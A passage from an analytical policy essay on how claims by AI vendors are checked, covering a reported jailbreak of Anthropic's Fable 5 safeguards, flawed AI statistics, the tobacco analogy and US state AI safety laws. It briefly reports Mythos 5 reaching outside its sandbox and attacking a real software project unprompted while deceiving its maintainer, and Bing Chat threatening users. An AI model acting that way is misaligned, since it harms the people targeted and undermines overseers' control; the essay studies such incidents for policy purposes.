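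Anthropic then gave the same task to other models and reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. It named eight, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, Amazon's result was not evidence that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's special abilities, because a much weaker model could do the same without a jailbreak.

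Success on an easy task doesn't show that the technique would fail on harder ones. Anthropic says the technique opened up only routine defensive work, which Fable's safeguards block as a precaution. Its published account doesn't describe any attempt to use the technique for something more dangerous, which would have settled the question.

Moussouris, an outside specialist, supports Anthropic's reading and called the government's response "way out of line" with the report. Her view is useful evidence, although Anthropic chose who saw the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. The letter is evidence of what experienced people thought of the policy, but it is not evidence that they had read Amazon's findings.

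Officials were also worried about the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. Much of the public evidence of what Mythos could do came from Anthropic, which had said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. On 30 June it repeated that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. It also maintained that Fable's safeguards kept ordinary users from accessing those abilities. Both claims can be true, but officials who believed the first had good reason to be alarmed by a weakness in the safeguards.

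The government could check Anthropic's claims itself. Its security agencies had worked with the company on the release of Mythos, and Anthropic says the government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

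Some officials had wanted controls before Amazon found anything. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the firm cut off one global telecommunications company soon after the government asked.

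Semafor also reported a more serious allegation, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having already used the jailbreak. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) repeated this but noted that the sources were unnamed, that nobody could say what the suspicion was based on, and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with it. Amazon's report may therefore have been only the last of several reasons for the order, and perhaps not the main one.

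### How much of this is public

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the government had not disclosed the letter, but Bloomberg published a leaked copy. According to Dawn, the letter named the danger that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Both accounts can be true because a letter can name a danger without explaining what makes it likely.

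On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked for the factual basis of the order, the technical evaluations behind it and the names of the people who prepared them. It also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard and whether unrestricted models had the same capability. The last question was central to the dispute because Anthropic had already said that other models could find the same flaws.

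At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. S&P Global's account of the hearing mentions no test results.

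The fullest public description of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, so the public is relying on the company being regulated for an account of what the government's testers concluded. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the testers thought highly of the safeguards Fable had when the department shut it down. The shutdown could still be consistent with that view, because CAISI may have tested the old safeguards only after the order, and even very strong safeguards might not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model.

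The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own measurement, blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Miami Herald reported the 99% figure without attributing it to Anthropic in that passage, and wrote that CAISI had "independently tested and approved" the safeguards. The claim of approval had some official backing, because Lutnick had announced that officials worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

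The order can't yet be classed as a case of manufactured certainty, because most of the officials' evidence is secret or was never written down. Kessler may be right that the government had done a proper evaluation, but nobody outside it can check.

### Why some claims were quick to check

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-6 Astra, which had mismatched scores on puzzle games, belongs in the same comparison because a more limited version of the claim held up.

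| Claim | Evidence behind it | Who checked it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks | Every attack by eight gangs | Outside security researchers | MIT Sloan withdrew the paper |
| AI could save UK public services £40 billion a year | An unpublished government analysis | A newsletter writer | Still an untested forecast |
| GPT-6 Astra far outscores its predecessor on puzzle games | Scores from two different harnesses | The benchmark's own operator | True, by a smaller margin than in the launch table |
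| A jailbreak gets past Fable 5's safeguards | Amazon's report | Anthropic, Moussouris and the government | True, but its seriousness is disputed |

The two claims about particular models were the easiest to check, because the people checking them had the model and could run the test themselves. Anthropic had accepted within a day that Amazon's technique worked.

The jailbreak's seriousness was much harder to settle, partly because the industry had no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. Anthropic's tests suggest this jailbreak would score low on the first measure. But Anthropic officials had also tried to reassure the administration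 by saying that the jailbreak was relatively simple, and the proposed scale would rate a jailbreak as more serious if it takes little effort to use.

The ransomware figure could have been discredited just as quickly. Adding up the eight numbers in the paper takes about a minute and shows how the researchers reached 80%. The paper is dated 10 April, and Sivesind was still repeating the figure on 11 September. The paper was available throughout, but few readers look for mistakes in a table with MIT's name on it. Judging whether the gangs used AI took more specialised knowledge, which Beaumont happened to have.

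Nobody outside government could do the same for the £40 billion. A critic could attack the institute's assumptions but not examine the original analysis.

### Where the corrections went

The same journalist wrote both of TechRadar's stories about the ransomware paper. The second story reported that "several outlets" had cited the figure but, as Pixel Envy pointed out, didn't mention that TechRadar was one of them. The first story still had no correction in March 2026, so anyone who found it through a search engine would read that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI but wouldn't learn about the withdrawal.

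MIT Sloan did change its own article. The current version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, opens with an editor's note that the school has removed references to a working paper "that is being updated following recent reviews". The note includes neither the figure nor an explanation of what was wrong with it. Someone who went to MIT to check the 80% figure from the news would find an article from the same experts about AI attacks, with no sign that it had ever included the number. TNW's correction about the puzzle scores was more helpful because it explained what had been wrong with the comparison.

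In their July statements, Lutnick and Kessler did not say which description of Amazon's finding the government now accepts. Lutnick presented Fable's return as the result of two weeks of joint analysis, and Kessler defended the original order. In early August the administration reportedly completed a framework for testing new models before their release. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration declined to publish the framework.

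## What are the strongest objections to the comparison?

Comparing AI companies with tobacco, radium and drug companies amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Vendors profit when people believe their claims.
2. Vendors control much of the evidence for those claims.
3. People who repeat the claims drop the qualifiers.

The conclusion is that what people generally accept about AI is biased in the vendors' favour.

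That conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that we know which beliefs favour a vendor. A tobacco company wanted people to think cigarettes were harmless, but an AI company might gain from a reputation for safety, for power or even for danger. The second is that no opposing bias is as large. If other people's mistakes make AI look worse than it is, they could cancel out or outweigh the bias in vendors' favour.

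### What the tobacco comparison rests on

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared how tobacco and technology companies fund universities. They found four purposes behind the tobacco money: to look socially responsible, to influence universities' decisions, to steer research questions, and to find sympathetic academics. They then looked for technology companies doing the same things.

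Some of the parallels are closer than others. Imperial Tobacco stopped funding a law conference at the University of Toronto after law students there helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. Leaked documents showed that Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone", but those scientists were its own employees.

Abdalla and Abdalla also counted the financial ties that computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had to 14 large technology companies. A tie could be a grant or award, funding as a graduate student, or a past job.

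| Group | Tie | No tie | Unknown | Share with a tie, leaving out unknowns | Share with a tie, out of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science faculty | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% |
| Those working on AI | 75 | 10 | 50 | 88% | 56% |
| Those with a paper on AI ethics | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% |

Each true share must lie between the figure in the last column and a higher one that counts every unknown as a tie. For the ethics researchers, that range is 65% to 98%. The AI row may contain a mistake, since the figures for the four universities add up to 61 people with ties, not 75.

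Critics of the industry have repeated these numbers without mentioning the unknowns. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) wrote that 88% of AI faculty and 97% of ethics faculty at "a handful of prestigious universities" had taken money from the companies or worked for them. A caption in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also omits the limit to four universities, attributing such ties to "the large majority of academic CS faculty". These writers weren't selling AI, so people also drop qualifiers from claims that count against vendors.

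A tie to a company isn't proof of bias, and someone who held a company fellowship as a student may now be a fierce critic of that company. Abdalla and Abdalla don't accuse individual researchers of dishonesty or claim that the companies intend to distort research. They point out that we know the tobacco companies' intentions only because lawsuits exposed their files. They argue that money affects research whatever anyone intends, and they note that Google made much the same argument when it dismissed a watchdog group's research on the grounds that Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

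Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the analogy with tobacco is imperfect, since most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They also admit to choosing tobacco partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", after early readers had insisted that peer review was enough protection. Disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google, though researchers can still use the history of tobacco to decide what to look for in AI.

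### Claims that anyone can check

A smoker who switched to a low-tar brand couldn't tell from smoking it whether it was safer, because lung cancer takes decades to appear, but a company that buys an AI model to write software soon finds out whether the software runs. A vendor that sells subscriptions profits when customers believe its claims, but it loses money when they discover that a claim was false and cancel. Cigarette makers faced no comparable pressure. The pressure on AI vendors is still imperfect, since the programmers in Becker's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

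Readers can check some vendor claims without trusting the vendor. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest example, and published prices are almost as easy to check. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 primer for policymakers, repeats a statement by OpenAI's Dane Vahey that the price of AI models fell by 99% in 18 months. The primer hedges the figure and directs readers to archived copies of OpenAI's price list, where they can check it.

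However, the price list is not enough evidence for every question the primer uses it to address. The primer cites the figure when discussing whether AI companies are worth what investors pay for them. Falling prices benefit customers, but they don't show what it costs OpenAI to run the models or whether it makes money at those prices.

A vendor also chooses which checkable results to publish. Suppose a company gives its model 1,000 unsolved maths problems, the model solves five, and the company publishes only those five correct proofs. Even one of them is enough to show that the model can do something remarkable, but nobody outside the company can know that the success rate was 0.5% without the full record of attempts. Safety usually depends on how often something happens, so a vendor's control of the evidence matters much more for claims about safety than for claims about what a model can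 do.

### Companies that warn about their own products

Tobacco companies denied for decades that their product was dangerous, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly warned that AI could threaten humanity's survival. We would not expect such warnings from vendors that profit from reassuring the public.

Kayser-Bril (2026), writing for AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that monitors automated decision-making, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies' warnings of catastrophe serve the same purpose as the doubt that tobacco companies spread. In early 2023, politicians were discussing harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Elon Musk and other executives then called for a pause in building new language models, but none of them paused.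 On this account, talk of future catastrophe made present harms look small and let the companies claim that only they could control what they had built.

Kayser-Bril supports this with the European Commission's change of language. A 2021 Commission document did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the executives' warning, then within seconds praised the voluntary rules that companies had drawn up in the United States. A few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

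The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that executives and politicians were both reacting to how good ChatGPT was when it came out in November 2022. Kayser-Bril offers no internal documents and thinks a secret plan unlikely, suggesting instead that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

Others have proposed different benefits. Hiscott describes a cynical reading in which executives exaggerate the danger of AI so that regulators will turn to them for guidance. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* focuses on investors, who can present a risky bet as a moral duty if the future of humanity depends on it.

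Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments to test the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present problems. According to DIZH, a research initiative in Zurich, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, and they remained highly concerned about present problems even after reading dramatic warnings. That is good evidence that fear of catastrophe doesn't displace other worries among the general public. It is weaker evidence about parliaments, because a committee has limited time, and the hours it spends on extinction are not available for deepfakes, even if its members worry about both.

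Some people go further and accuse the companies of inventing the danger. Uljan Sharka runs Domyn, which the European Union chose to build an open-source AI model. In *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026), he says the technology has reached a plateau and that OpenAI and Anthropic talk of doom to raise their valuations before selling shares. Domyn competes with both, so Sharka has an interest too. He is also wrong about the plateau, as the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 shows.

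OpenAI and Anthropic answered that their fears come from private tests and from models Sharka has never seen. That may well be true, but they are asking the public to trust evidence that only the vendors hold, as they do when they say a model is safe.

The better reply comes from the UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell AI. It was running its own test when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July. The incident confirms that a leading model can attack real targets without anyone asking it to, though no test could establish in advance that AI will wipe out humanity.

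Warnings can also hurt the company that issues them. Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do probably contributed to the June 2026 order against it. This doesn't prove that the warning was sincere, because a company may misjudge how its marketing will be received. But if the theory counts both denying and admitting danger as helping the industry, then nothing a company says could be evidence against it.

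We can test the theory by asking what kind of warning a marketing department would choose. It would probably be about the distant future, hard to check, and flattering to the product. Anthropic's admission about how often Mythos 5 reached outside its sandbox fits that description badly. Warnings that "AI" might one day end civilisation fit it much better, though people can make them sincerely.

### Studies that leave AI looking weaker than it is

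Academic researchers with no product to sell can also mislead readers about AI. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined how far the language models that researchers tested were behind the best ones available. It covered 18,574 papers, nearly all from January 2022 to April 2026, that tested named models on tasks in medicine, law, education and other applied fields.

For each paper, they took the strongest model it had tested and looked up its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. They subtracted this from the score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test. Across the 12,668 papers for which they could do this, the median gap was 10.45 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart.

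The size of the gap depends heavily on assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave the test date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. An earlier test date makes the gap smaller, because fewer of the better models existed then.

| Papers and assumption | Median gap |
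|---|---|
| Unstated tests took place on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Unstated tests took place 180 days before publication | 10.45 |
| Unstated tests took place 365 days before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 usable papers that state a date | 3.52 |

The last figure doesn't depend on guessed dates, but it may not hold for the other papers. Medical researchers stated the date in 28% of their papers and coding researchers in only 5%, so the 746 papers are not a typical sample. We can be confident that most papers tested models behind the best available, but not that the usual gap was 10 points.

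A second assumption matters less. Many papers identified the model they tested only as "ChatGPT", and the main analysis treated this as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early version. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead chose the version by date, the median gap fell to 9.01.

The gap grew by about 4 points a year, roughly a third as fast as the best models improved. Academic publishing is slow, and access to the best models costs money, but the study can't show how much either contributed to the gap.

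Papers that test old models would cause less confusion if they were clear about what they tested. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models in general instead of the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor give a hypothetical example in which researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without letting it reason at length or use tools. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI does. A hurried doctor would have no reason to suspect that a better model might succeed. Even in the full texts, only 21.2% of papers on models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, to make reporting more complete.

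An AI model did most of the reading for this study, after a search that probably found about 60% of the relevant papers on two of its topics. Two people coded a sample to check the AI's work. The 52.5% becomes 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on whose judgement is used as the standard, so "about half" is a safe summary.

Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models, so their study doesn't show that half the literature is wrong. A better model might fail at the same task, and they warn that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They also expected papers with negative conclusions to be further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference, so the study doesn't support the suspicion that sceptics pick weak models to get bad results.

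Outdated results can also help vendors. Suppose researchers find that a two-year-old model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but their abstract says that "AI" can't. A regulator who reads the abstract may worry less about a new model that can help someone make one.

### "95% of AI pilots fail"

In August 2025 a report with MIT's name on it convinced many people that AI was failing in business. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025) opens with the finding that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI. Several business magazines put the figure in headlines. Shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies fell that week. Kahn reported in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) that investors were reacting to the study and to Sam Altman's remarks about a bubble.

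The other 5% refers to different things in different places:

- In the opening sentence, it must be the organisations that get some return.
- In the summary, it is the pilot projects "extracting millions in value".
- In the body of the report, it is the custom AI tools for businesses that reach production.
- In an early news story by Estrada (2025), it is the pilots that achieve "rapid revenue acceleration".

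These could be the same 5% only by coincidence, because a custom tool can go into production and earn nothing, and a company with no custom tools can save money by using ChatGPT.

The report's own figures don't support a 95% failure rate for pilots. It states that 60% of organisations evaluated custom or vendor-sold tools, 20% reached a pilot and 5% reached production. If all three percentages refer to the same organisations, a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general-purpose chatbots, about 83% of pilots led to use. The report also counted a custom tool as a success only if users or executives described "a marked and sustained productivity and/or P&L [profit and loss] impact". Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointed out that a tool could miss that standard and still bring some return.

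Accounts of the method differ. AI News describes 52 structured interviews, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public AI projects. Kahn describes interviews with 150 executives, a survey of 350 employees and a review of 300 projects. MIT NANDA itself calls the figures on custom tools "directionally accurate" and warns that its sample of 52 organisations may not represent the wider market; five per cent of that sample is fewer than three organisations.

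The publisher also had something to gain. NANDA, short for "Networked Agents and Decentralized AI", is a project that designs ways for AI agents to work together. The report attributes the failures mainly to tools that can't remember or learn, then names NANDA among the technologies that will help companies succeed. It warns that "the window to do this is narrow." Kahn noted this interest but saw no sign that NANDA had skewed its results.

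Raynovich (2025) was harsher in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, and wondered whether the report was a disguised marketing project. Raynovich's analyst firm sells its own research on business AI, and Raynovich admits that its database of more than 130 cases contains mostly successes. The article argues that 95% of companies can't be failing if some of the largest are succeeding. That doesn't follow, because a few large companies could easily be among the other 5%.

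Many AI projects probably do fail. Kahn cites a 2023 finding by the consultancy Capgemini that 88% of pilots never reached production, and a 2025 S&P Global finding that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. These figures measure different things, and neither shows that 95% of organisations got nothing.

The 95% figure meets the definition of manufactured certainty. Its source had an interest in the claim, and the report's opening sentence encouraged readers to believe it more firmly than the evidence allowed, as many did. Unlike the claims in the earlier cases, this one made existing AI products look bad. Someone who believed it because it came from MIT and contradicted the hype would have been relying on a party with its own technology to promote.

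### When asking for proof causes delay

Readers who learn to distrust vendors will ask for more evidence, but companies that want to avoid regulation also ask for more evidence. A vendor could respond to a worrying safety test with the same criticisms that people make of its benchmarks. It could object that the sample was small, that the testers used the wrong harness, or that the model has since changed, and some of those objections might be right.

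In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue that setting the standard of evidence too high can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A regulator who waits for evidence about such failures therefore depends on companies to volunteer it.

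Companies also have a reason to avoid creating evidence they might later want to hide. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses about engineers who email their supervisors about a possible design flaw, because the email could help the other side in a lawsuit.

Casper and colleagues base their solution on the difference between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, since registering models, documenting risks and reporting incidents all produce evidence.

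A little arithmetic supports the distinction. Let *p* be the chance of an accident without the rule, *L* the loss from an accident, *e* the share of such accidents the rule would prevent, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule is worth having if *peL* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/(*eL*).

If an accident would cost $1 billion, a ban that costs $500 million in lost benefits and always prevents the accident is worthwhile only if the chance of an accident is above 50%. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and prevents just one accident in ten is worthwhile if the chance is above 10%. The evidence that justifies the reporting rule may be far too weak to justify the ban. These numbers are invented, and a reporting rule that cost $100 million and worked no better would never be worthwhile. Casper and colleagues call the costs of some process rules negligible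 but don't measure them.

They also use the tobacco comparison less carefully than they could. They quote a former tobacco executive who called a demand for scientific proof "usually the first reaction of the guilty", but honest scientists demand proof too. By 1965, when a doctor told Congress to wait for better evidence on smoking, large studies had already linked cigarettes to lung cancer. Nobody had comparable data on AI catastrophes in 2024, so people who asked for more evidence then were not necessarily stalling.

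One of their main examples is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with 17 authors. Five had undisclosed ties to companies, including a vice president at Meta and several company founders. The article later gained a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name them. The article should have disclosed these ties, but they don't show that it was wrong. Another author was Alondra Nelson, a sharp critic of secrecy in AI companies. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one camp.

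Holding evidence to a double standard is a better sign of bad faith than asking for evidence. A company that advertises a model's ability based on one benchmark can't reasonably insist on years of replication before it accepts a test that shows danger. Critics apply the same double standard if they accept the 95% figure at once but dismiss every favourable result as marketing.

### What survives of each premise

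Vendors profit when people believe their claims, but so do their rivals and the people who sell alternatives. Knowing that a source has an interest helps only if we can tell which belief would serve that interest. This is usually obvious when the source claims that a product works, but often unclear when it warns that the product is dangerous.

Vendors control the evidence for some claims much more than for others. They have almost no control over whether a published proof is correct, and limited control over what outsiders find when they test a released model. They have a great deal of control over unpublished tests, failure rates, training data and incidents inside the company.

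The premise about dropped qualifiers is the best supported, but it isn't specific to vendors. Critics dropped them from the figures on university funding, researchers from their own abstracts, and journalists from the 95% report. We can't conclude from this premise alone that the resulting errors favour anyone.

Nobody has added up the errors on both sides, so the general conclusion that accepted beliefs about AI favour vendors is unproven. But where a vendor has a clear interest in a claim, holds most of the evidence and can keep outsiders from checking it, beliefs will tend to favour the vendor, because the people who might correct them lack the data.

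Those conditions apply more often to claims about safety than to claims about ability. Outdated studies mostly make AI look less able than it is. An official who relies on both vendor claims and outdated studies could easily end up too sceptical about what AI can do and too trusting about how safe it is.

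## What can policymakers do when vendors hold most of the evidence?

An official who has to approve, restrict or buy an AI system can rarely wait until outsiders have checked all of the vendor's claims. Waiting also has consequences, because people keep using the system in the meantime. Officials can read the vendor's evidence more carefully and use the law or their own budgets to get better evidence.

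### Admissions and reassurances

American courts usually exclude hearsay, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that no reasonable person would make them without believing them. Similar reasoning applies to vendors. Suppose a company would publish a reassuring safety result 90% of the time if its model were safe, and 60% of the time if it were dangerous, because it could usually find some test that the model passed. The reassurance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so someone who started at even odds should be 60% confident that the model is safe. Suppose the same company would admit to a serious flaw 40% of the time if the flaw existed and 2% of the time if it didn't. The admission has a likelihood ratio of 20, so someone who started at even odds should be about 95% confident that the flaw exists.

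These numbers are invented. In practice, it can be hard to tell which statements are admissions. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, its chief executive said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk. That was partly a boast, since a model that is good at hacking is probably good at programming too. OpenAI also said, reassuringly, that the model could not work independently for long periods and therefore didn't need certain extra safeguards, which saved the company work.

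Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests. This admission was less prominent but the most useful statement, and an official should give it a lot of weight because it doesn't make the model look impressive and it weakens OpenAI's own argument for leaving out the safeguards.

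### When a small probability is enough

As with bans and reporting rules, how much proof policymakers should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. A precaution that costs $1 and would prevent $500 of harm is worth taking if the probability of the harm is above 1/500, or 0.2%.

The vendor estimates the probability at 0.1%. At that rate the expected loss from doing nothing is 0.5, which is less than the cost of the precaution, so an official who accepts the estimate should wait. An outside group puts the probability at 1%. The official trusts the vendor more, and gives its estimate 80% of the weight and the outsiders' estimate 20%:

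0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%

The expected loss is now 1.4, so the official should take the precaution even while thinking the vendor is probably right. Any weight above one-ninth on the outside estimate would have justified it.

The result depends on how the official combines the estimates. A weighted average makes sense if one of the two parties has the right figure and the official doesn't know which. If both are making rough guesses at the same quantity, it is at least as reasonable to average the logarithms, which gives 0.16%, and the official should wait. I would use the weighted average if the official worries that the vendor has left something out, because the vendor's figure may then be completely wrong rather than just imprecise. If the precaution prevented the harm only half the time, the threshold would rise to 0.4%, and the official should wait.

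Finding out who is right is often better than either acting or waiting. Suppose a quick test would settle the question, with an 80% chance of supporting the vendor and a 20% chance of supporting the outsiders. If it supported the vendor, the official would wait, at an expected loss of 0.5. If it supported the outsiders, the official would take the precaution, at a loss of 1. The average loss is 0.6, compared with 1 for taking the precaution at once, so the test is worth up to 0.4 units. Much recent AI law is meant to get this kind of information from companies.

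### What California and New York require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety evidence that large AI developers must produce. The laws are California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) and SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of the duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

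| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

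A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does when one is, and how it uses outside testers. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside testing. It can include this summary in a system card.

All three laws ban "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that sincerely believed something unreasonable is not exempt. The word "misleading" could cover a selective report in which every number is correct, though a court would have to decide that.

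The laws do not cover most vendor claims. They define "catastrophic risk" as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A company that exaggerated how well its model reads contracts or X-rays would not break these laws.

The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its own developer to evade the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the July 2026 attack by Mythos 5, and the model was deceiving a software maintainer, not Anthropic, so on a plain reading Anthropic would not have had to report it. The public learned of the attack because a government institute and Anthropic chose to disclose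 it.

Even reported incidents stay mostly private. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a report might explain how to repeat an attack. But a city choosing between two AI products won't be able to find out which one had a reported incident.

California's legislators could have gone further. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, amendments narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm, added the good-faith exemption, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and far less for the leading ones, so bad publicity may worry them more than the fine.

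### A company that interprets its own rules

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public test of SB 53. OpenAI's framework called for models with high cybersecurity risk to have special safeguards against things like deception and sabotage. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

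OpenAI may have meant that all along, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it, and ran the tests that showed the rule didn't apply. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. California's attorney general, the only official who can sue under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A state could avoid such disputes by writing the safety rules itself, but legislators would struggle to keep detailed rules up to date. The California approach at least gave the Midas Project a published text to hold OpenAI to. But this gives companies a reason to write their next frameworks vaguely. Regulators could discourage that by requiring companies to give an example of a result that would cross each threshold.

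Another objection, raised in a discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that the ban on false statements could lead companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, because anything they say could be called misleading. They would still have to publish their risk summaries, but they could stop volunteering worrying details in interviews and blog posts, and those admissions deserve the most weight. The good-faith exemption helps here, even though it also protects some bad statements.

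### Auditors in Illinois

According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. Each year a large developer must hire an auditor with experience in AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company must publish the audit report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets, security and similar reasons.

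An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal discussions might have helped in the Codex dispute by checking whether staff had understood the safeguards rule in the narrower way before the release. An email from that time would be much better evidence than a later explanation.

The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework, but need not test the model. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), guidance from a US government agency, suggested that auditors check more broadly whether the "processes, controls, and performance of the system" were as claimed. The Illinois audit covers processes and controls, but not necessarily performance. A company with a weak framework could follow it perfectly and get a clean report, much as the Tobacco Institute's laboratory could honestly follow a test that misled smokers.

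The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so the auditor still has an incentive to get rehired. The developer can forbid note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect secrets but make the auditor's work harder to check later.

Companies told NTIA that standards for outside audits were less mature than their own internal methods, and some warned that having to publish internal assessments would make them less thorough. Both concerns are plausible. An engineer who expects a journalist to read a risk assessment may write a blander one. NTIA still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, and quoted a response calling self-certification "a clear conflict of interest". Illinois doesn't give a cost for its audits, so nobody can yet weigh that cost against what the audits find.

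### Europe's code of practice

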